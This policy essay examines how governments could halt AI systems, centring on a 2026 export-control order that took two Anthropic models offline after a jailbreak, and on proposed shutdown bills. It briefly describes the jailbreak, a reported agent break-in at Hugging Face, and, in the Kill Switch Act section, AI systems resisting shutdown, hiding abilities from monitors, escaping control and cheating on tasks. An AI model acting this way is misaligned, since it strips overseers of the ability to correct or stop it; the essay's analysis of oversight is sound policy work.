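Barnett is more optimistic than Colgan and colleagues about what governments could enforce, provided they act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Few companies can currently train the most advanced systems, and they need huge sites and chips from a small number of suppliers. If governments stopped only new training, people could keep using existing models, so a halt would cause much less disruption and probably less resistance. Officials would also need to inspect only a limited number of data centres, rather than every computer that could run a model.

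These two views can be reconciled because they address different problems. Colgan and colleagues ask how to stop a system that is already running out of control, while Barnett mainly wants to prevent companies from building one. The history supports Barnett's approach, since the government was much more successful at closing breweries than home stills, and at shutting down transmitters than receivers.

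His argument depends on existing models being safe enough to leave in use. If they are not, governments would have to control inference as well, including on small clusters, and most of the advantage of having few developers would disappear. He also admits that nobody knows how to recognise when it would be too late, because developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. He therefore recommends that governments start tracking chips and requiring reports from developers now, before deciding whether they want a halt.

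## The withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026

The halt the government ordered in June 2026 was unusually easy to enforce because Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were hosted models that Anthropic could safely switch off for everyone. Anthropic did so within five hours of receiving the order. The Commerce Department withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled.

### Three days on the market

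Anthropic released both models on June 9. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and block the answers.

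Officials were already uneasy about an earlier Mythos model that Anthropic had given to a small group in April. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations for access, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

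Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

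Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic left the models running until it received a formal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that arrived at 5:21 p.m. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

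The letter told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It did not forbid Americans to use the models, but they also lost access because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, as the company explained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

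### How an is-informed letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It can do this by publishing a rule, but sending an is-informed letter to a single company is much faster because it requires no prior public notice or comment. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

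The June 12 letter cited two of the department's powers, which Mayer Brown describes. The department can place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and it can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The letter nevertheless covered foreign nationals from every country, including allies.

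It also covered people inside the United States, because export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". A Canadian engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco who was not a permanent resident therefore needed a licence to use the model.

According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, or treated using a model over the internet as an export. The department's own officials had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

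One of the government's two possible answers relies on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the responses. If foreigners can copy a model's abilities this way, giving them access begins to look like transferring technology. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to the source code.

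*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) raises the other possibility, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they would help someone build tools for a cyberattack. This reading fits the danger better, but it supports blocking only those answers, not stopping a customer in France from using Fable 5 to edit a report. Rozenshtein notes that a blanket ban would need a further finding that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

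### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that a trusted partner had found a serious flaw and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos, so only its safeguards kept Mythos's hacking abilities from the public.

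Anthropic replied that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company later tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

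Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it had tested, while the government published no evidence of its own. From the public record, this jailbreak seems to have done little harm. The government had a better argument about future jailbreaks, because Anthropic itself thought that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, one day. Anthropic replied that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so requiring this would stop nearly all new releases.

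### Suspicion of a political motive

The administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute with the company over military use of Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record that officials submitted to justify their actions in that dispute "slim". When the June letter went out, Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

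Officials' remarks added to the suspicion. One told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that some people in the administration had wanted to give Anthropic another chance and now regretted it. Anthropic had also worsened relations by consulting a security expert whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat".

A White House official said the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated to the order. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little reason to help a campaign against it. The reported pressure from the National Security Agency also began before anyone told the White House about the jailbreak. Hostility towards Anthropic probably made officials quicker to act drastically, and people who spoke to Axios said personality differences had contributed. The evidence that hostility was the main reason for the order is much weaker.

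### No interagency review

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter on June 18, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had relied on, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology for control.

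Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July, where he testified that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve is-informed letters. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's assessment of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

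Kessler may be right about is-informed letters in general, but this letter also relied on the power over emerging technologies, which has its own process. In his reported answer, he did not explain why the department could skip that process. A review might have taken days or weeks, which is a serious drawback if a danger is urgent. It might also have revealed that a ban on foreigners would cut off Americans too, including people using the models to defend computer networks.

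### Negotiating the return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington within two days. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts said was impossible. The talks had stalled by June 16 but soon resumed.

Access came back in stages:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| June 26 | More than 100 approved US institutions could use Mythos 5, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's own |
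| June 30 | The department lifted the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returned to users worldwide |

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) notes that Lutnick's June 26 letter did not mention Fable 5. The government therefore restored Mythos first, although it had fewer safeguards, because it could name and vet the users. Similarly, when the FAA reopened US airspace in 2001, it started with the flights it could check most easily.

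During the halt, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the improvement probably mattered less to the settlement than Anthropic's promises about its future conduct.

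*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls listed three of Anthropic's promises: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for the two models and future ones, and to report malicious activity. The department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to major new models and computing power to test them. Through these commitments, an order about two models gave officials influence over future models.

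### OpenAI delays GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release its GPT-5.6 model at the same time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the release with Lutnick on June 24, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later, at the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to selected partners. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts their number at around 20. The general release followed in July.

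No published order compelled OpenAI to limit the release. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the limited preview a short-term step and said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of a similar letter cannot explain all of its cooperation. But it agreed to the limit after seeing what could happen to a company that refused an informal request.

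### The order's legality, enforcement and duration

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The department lifted the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide, although Legion could argue that the threat to restore the controls meant the dispute was not over. The government had similarly avoided a final ruling on the Montgomery Ward seizure by returning the stores.

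The order was therefore never tested in court, and the legal case for it looked weaker once the letter became public. Rozenshtein had called the order's legal framework plausible on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the text. The later Harvard Law Review essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain", and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune it was "on very shaky legal ground". Export law covers model weights most clearly, but Anthropic's customers never received the weights, so the part of the order that took the models away from the public depended on the government's weakest claim, that access to a model is an export.

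Enforcement was much more successful. Anthropic controlled access to both models and chose to obey, so officials did not have to seize a data centre or search for copies. The company was already suing over the supply chain label, so it was willing to fight the administration in court. But *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which an open conflict could have put at risk. A company with less to lose might have waited for a judge to order it to comply.

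The order was also narrow. It stopped people from using two models, but Anthropic could keep selling its older models and training new ones. It did not cover other companies' models, including those that reproduced Fable 5's results in Anthropic's tests. One of these was Kimi K2.7, whose Chinese developer was not bound by a letter to Anthropic.

The eighteen-day halt was too short to show whether a halt could survive sustained opposition, but pressure to end it grew quickly. Security experts complained that defenders had lost a useful tool, and European officials were frustrated that Washington could cut off technology they relied on. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could also shake confidence in the American AI industry, which gave the administration a reason to settle. The order lasted long enough if its purpose was to fix one jailbreak, but not if officials wanted safeguards that nobody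 could get around.

### A licensing system in practice?

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed a much milder executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models qualified. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners.

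The executive order says that nothing in its section on AI releases authorizes a mandatory licensing requirement. But it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department was still able to use export law ten days later. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary system would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's process.

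For this reason, critics argue that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The day after the letter, someone familiar with the June dispute had likewise predicted to Axios that companies would not dare to defy the White House. An official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration.

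The evidence for this is one order and one request, and OpenAI might have cooperated anyway. But a developer planning to release a model at Mythos's level would take a serious risk by ignoring the government, so the description is largely fair. Under an ordinary licensing law, the developer would usually also know which models need approval, how long officials have to decide and how to appeal. Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. Bills in Congress would create a formal power to halt AI systems, but none had become law by early October, when Perez found that the country still had no federal system for stopping AI.

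The administration finished its voluntary framework around the start of August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued for it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

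On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which totaled 60 pages. They include a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Officials withheld that document under exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal communications. They have an obvious reason to keep their tests of hacking ability secret, but it applies much less to the framework's legal authority, which Protect Democracy had also asked about.

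## Applying the precedents to three AI halts

At the end of 2026, an official who wanted to stop a dangerous AI system might need to shut down one model on one company's computers, halt every large training run in the country, or stop the use of a model file that people around the world had already copied. Existing law would help with the first, much less with the second, and almost not at all with the third. Several proposals would add new powers, but mostly over company-hosted models, which the government can already stop most easily.

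### Switching off one hosted model

Suppose government testers find that a popular hosted model will help almost anyone break into a power station's computers, and its developer refuses to withdraw it. The government would order the developer to switch it off. If cloud companies also sold access to the model from their own data centres, the government would have to order each of them to switch it off too.

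The government could act fastest by sending a letter under export law, as the Commerce Department did in June. But a company that could check its customers' nationality might obey the letter and keep serving Americans. It could also argue in court that using a model over the internet is not an export. The Defense Production Act fits less well because a halt would not relieve a shortage. The president could instead issue a temporary order on his own constitutional authority while he asked Congress for a law, which several justices left open as a possibility in the steel case.

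Wilfully violating export controls is a crime, punishable under the Export Control Reform Act by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The prison term would worry executives, but a prosecution would take months, and they could say they had honestly believed the letter was unlawful. The government would do better to ask a federal judge for a restraining order on the first day. If the judge found the claim plausible enough to grant one, the company would have to obey until a court lifted it, or face daily fines.

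The developer would bear most of the cost. If the model earned $40 million a day after computing costs, three weeks offline would cost $840 million. The government would probably owe none of that, because it would not have occupied or used anything. Business customers would lose money too, and some might sue the developer for breaking its contracts.

The best precedent is the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, which stopped one product until its maker had repaired it. An AI order could likewise state which abuse the developer must prevent and who will test the repair. The test itself would be less comparable, because a developer that blocks one jailbreak cannot prove there isn't another. Officials would have to accept a pass mark, such as a team of experts failing to get a working attack out of the model in two weeks. If the repair took five days and the testing fourteen, vetted customers could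 regain access on about the twentieth day, and everyone else soon afterwards. The June halt lasted almost as long, but Anthropic had to negotiate the conditions for ending it.

### Pausing large training runs for 30 days

An industry-wide pause makes more sense if the danger comes from something many companies are doing. Suppose several developers discover that a new training method produces models that hide their abilities from testers. Few companies train at the largest scale, so a pause order could name each one, along with the cloud companies that rent them chips.

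The order would also have to define a large run. President Biden's reporting rule counted total computing operations, but a company could stop just below such a limit and start a second run. A limit on the number of chips used in one training job, such as 10,000, would be easier for an inspector to check.

No existing statute clearly authorizes such a pause, so the president would be relying on the Constitution, as Truman did. He could strengthen his position by following the best precedent for this case, the bank closure of 1933, and seeking Congress's approval at once. He could send Congress a bill on the morning of the order and have the order lapse after ten days unless Congress voted to extend it to the thirtieth day.

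The bank closure, however, is a poor guide to how AI developers would behave, because they would not welcome a halt as the banks did. A president cannot create a crime by proclamation, so a company that kept training would risk no criminal penalty until Congress passed the bill or a judge issued an order. The judge might instead side with the company. Truman kept the steel mills for nearly eight weeks while the courts considered the case, so a 30-day order might remain in force for most of its term before a court stopped it. But a judge who thought a training ban plainly unlawful could block it within days.

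Companies that obeyed would save a copy of each unfinished model, stop the run and confirm in writing that they had done so. Inspectors would then need access to each data centre's records to check.

The cost would depend on what else the companies could do with the chips. At a rental price of $3 an hour, 100,000 idle chips would waste $216 million in 30 days. If companies could use the chips to serve customers, they would lose much less, but they could cheat more easily. A court probably would not make the government compensate companies for a month-long restriction on a whole industry.

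On the thirty-first day, every company could resume from its saved copy. The pause would have achieved little unless somebody had used the month to develop a test for hidden abilities. Without one, officials could keep finding reasons to extend the pause, as they did with the gold mine closure.

### Stopping a model that people have already downloaded

Now suppose the model that helps people attack power stations has open weights, and 200,000 people around the world have copies. The government could order American websites to remove the model and American cloud companies to stop running it. These companies are easy to find and have other business to protect, so most would probably comply. But officials would not know who else had a copy, and they could not give orders to users abroad.

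The government has only a weak legal basis even for orders to the websites and cloud companies. Export regulations generally do not cover already published software. Congress could make it a crime to run the model, but defendants would raise free-speech objections, and prosecutors would need evidence from inside homes and private offices. The government could punish a large cloud company for defying an order, but it would rarely catch an individual running the model.

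Even if officials eliminated 99 percent of the copies, 2,000 would remain, far too many if one skilled user could black out a region.

Businesses that had built products on the model would pay to replace it, and taxpayers would pay for enforcement. The government would probably owe no compensation for banning the model's use. People forced to hand over computers or drives would have a better claim to compensation.

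Prohibition fits this case best, since it closed the breweries but not the kitchen stills. An AI halt would be harder to enforce in one respect, though. Illegal producers had to keep replacing the alcohol people drank, which gave agents new chances to find them. Running a model doesn't use it up, and copying it costs almost nothing.

Prohibition ended in repeal, but a ban on a downloaded model might stop mattering once power companies had repaired the flaws the model could exploit. The most useful order would therefore keep the model off large commercial services for a few months while the companies made those repairs. Officials should describe this as a delay, because they could not keep a promise to remove the model from circulation.

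### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal for a shutdown power is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

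The Secretary could issue an order only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- an AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
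- it escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill would not help with the hosted model in the first case, because nobody has yet used that model to attack a power station. It probably would not have covered the June halt either, since nobody had reported serious harm from the jailbreak. The government would often have to wait for serious harm, the equivalent of the first 737 MAX crash, before it could use the bill.

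The bill also has a gap for new models. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, but only if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. Read literally, it would not cover a model released this year, because that model earned nothing last year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out another gap. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the breach that preceded it. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could close some of these gaps by regulation.

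A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision, sets no date on which a shutdown order expires, and offers no compensation.

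After a hearing, the Secretary could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it defied an emergency order. The model in the first case earns $40 million a day, so its developer could pay the fine and still keep $20 million a day. The more serious threat is a lawsuit by the Attorney General, which another clause allows. A judge could then order the company to comply and set a penalty high enough to make it do so.

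The bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair in November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, but he will then be part of the leadership that sets the House's agenda.

### The SAFE AI Act and California's plan

On November 19, three other House members published an outline of a broader bill, the SAFE AI Act. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would include emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That trigger would fit the first case much better than Lieu's does, because officials could act before anyone was hurt. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and due process. They are still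 taking advice on the bill's text, which must specify how long an order lasts and how a court reviews it.

California's government published its own recommendations a day earlier. The state would set safety standards for AI companies, require independent testing during and after training, and make companies develop verified procedures for shutting down their models. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also calls for a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

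Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, objects that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are standards of judgment, with no statement of what evidence would meet them. The criticism is fair, but a precise trigger also has a drawback, as the Kill Switch Act shows. A law could let officials act on a judgment of danger for a few days and require specific evidence after that.

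The cap on self-improvement comes closest to the power a president would need to pause training, but it would cover only one kind of development. Several leading developers are headquartered in California, but a state order would also be harder to enforce outside the state. A company could move a training run elsewhere in the country and argue that California had no authority over it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill containing a "kill switch" in 2024 but revived the idea in an executive order this September, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). He leaves office in January. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, but Newsom's recommendations have no legal force until the state legislature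 acts.

Congress could also override them. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would give the federal government power to block models and displace state AI laws. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would, as introduced, bar states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. That list does not include emergency shutdowns, but the bill has its own emergency authority, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. In November, one of the bill's sponsors proposed keeping state laws that protect people more than the federal rules would.

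Two more proposals go further. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced systems. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that if the tests suggested superintelligence was likely, the department would have to prepare options including "potential nationalization", a form of seizure. None of these proposals offers a convincing way to recall a model that people have already downloaded.

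### Would the powers outlast the emergency?

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government grows during each crisis and then shrinks only part of the way back, a pattern he called a ratchet. One reason is that people get used to what the government did in the emergency and accept more from it the next time.

The orders fit this theory badly, because the railroads, the telephone networks, Montgomery Ward's stores, the coal mines and the steel mills all went back to their owners, and the gold mines were free to reopen. The legal powers fit it much better. After 1920 the railroads had a stronger regulator than before the war, and Treasury licences for ordinary banking lasted until 1947. Roosevelt closed the banks under a law left over from the First World War. President Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran was still in force more than four decades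 later, because each of his successors renewed it.

Higgs's objection is therefore a good reason to put time limits on both a shutdown order and the law behind it. The AI Kill Switch Act has neither limit. An order could end after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it, and the law could expire after three or four years. The renewal has to come from Congress because presidents can otherwise keep renewing their own powers, as they have with the Iran emergency.

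Refusing to pass any new law would not avoid the ratchet. In June the Commerce Department had no statute written for halting AI models, so it stretched export law, and officials can still use its claim that access to a model is an export for other purposes. A narrow statute that expires could give them less excuse to stretch the law again.

### Could officials use a halt against their opponents?

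A shutdown power would let any administration hurt a company it disliked, which some people suspected had happened in June. The company might make concessions just to avoid an order.

The Kill Switch Act would make this easier in one respect. Its definition of lost control covers a system that pursues almost any unintended goal, which could include a coding assistant that cheats on a task. If most large developers have had such an incident, the Secretary could choose which of them to punish. The response must be proportionate to the incident, but the Secretary would judge whether it is and would also decide the company's first appeal.

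According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft proposing a narrower power, limited to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics said this would let technology firms decide how many deaths were acceptable. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high threshold for government action, but such a threshold also leaves less room for favouritism.

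The best protection would be to make officials treat similar models alike. They could be required to test competing models for the same danger and give the results to a court before ordering a halt, or within a few days in an emergency. This requirement would have been awkward for the government in June, when Anthropic found that several other models could reproduce what Fable 5 had done. A judge could also be required to end the order if the government missed its deadline for producing evidence.

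These rules would not stop an administration from making threats in private. But officials can already do that, as the Pentagon did in February, and companies currently have no special procedure for a quick hearing.

### Would a halt give foreign rivals the lead?

The strength of this objection depends on the kind of halt. Switching off one hosted model for three weeks barely changes a country's position, because the developer can keep training the next one.

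A 30-day training pause would reduce the American lead more. Suppose the best foreign developer is three months behind and keeps working at the same speed. If American companies made no progress during the pause, their lead would shrink to two months, and two more pauses would eliminate it. One pause would probably cause a smaller loss than this, since American researchers could still analyse existing models and plan their next runs. The country would also keep every model it already had, along with most of the world's AI computing power.

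A single short pause is therefore acceptable if the danger is serious. If companies cannot control the systems they are about to build, building one a month earlier than China does not make Americans safer. A careless rival might build the same system anyway, but a month is enough time to tell the rival's government what American researchers have found, and that government has its own reasons not to want an uncontrollable system.

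A long pause by the United States alone is much harder to defend, because foreign developers would eventually catch up and the halt would then protect nobody from their models. Any pause of more than a few months would need a mutual inspection agreement with China. Washington could use a short pause to start negotiating one, and set an end date for the pause so that China could not gain by prolonging the talks.

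### How long would the public support it?

Americans are worried enough about AI to accept the idea of a halt. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the polling organisation AP-NORC found that 64 percent of adults, including majorities in both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

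These polls measure worry, but a halt would require people to give something up. Most Americans opposed the Montgomery Ward seizure even though they supported the war it was meant to serve. Similarly, someone who wants AI companies to slow down may still be angry when a tool they use at work disappears.

Public support would probably last longest for a training pause, because people could still use every existing model. The companies and their investors would object from the first day, but most voters would notice little for several months. Switching off a popular model would annoy its users immediately, and in June the pressure to restore access grew within days. A ban on a downloaded model might remain popular until police started searching people's computers.

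The incoming Congress is more favourable to AI regulation than the present one. Democrats won both houses in November, and Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely. Such legislation would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they do not leave the country far behind China, but two weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

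A narrow power to stop one dangerous model therefore has a reasonable chance of becoming law in the next two years, especially since Trump's own administration has already withdrawn two models. A power to pause all large training runs is much less likely to pass unless there is a disaster first. If an AI disaster produced the urgency of the 1933 bank closure, Congress might pass whatever draft was ready, so the time limits and court review would need to be in that draft already.
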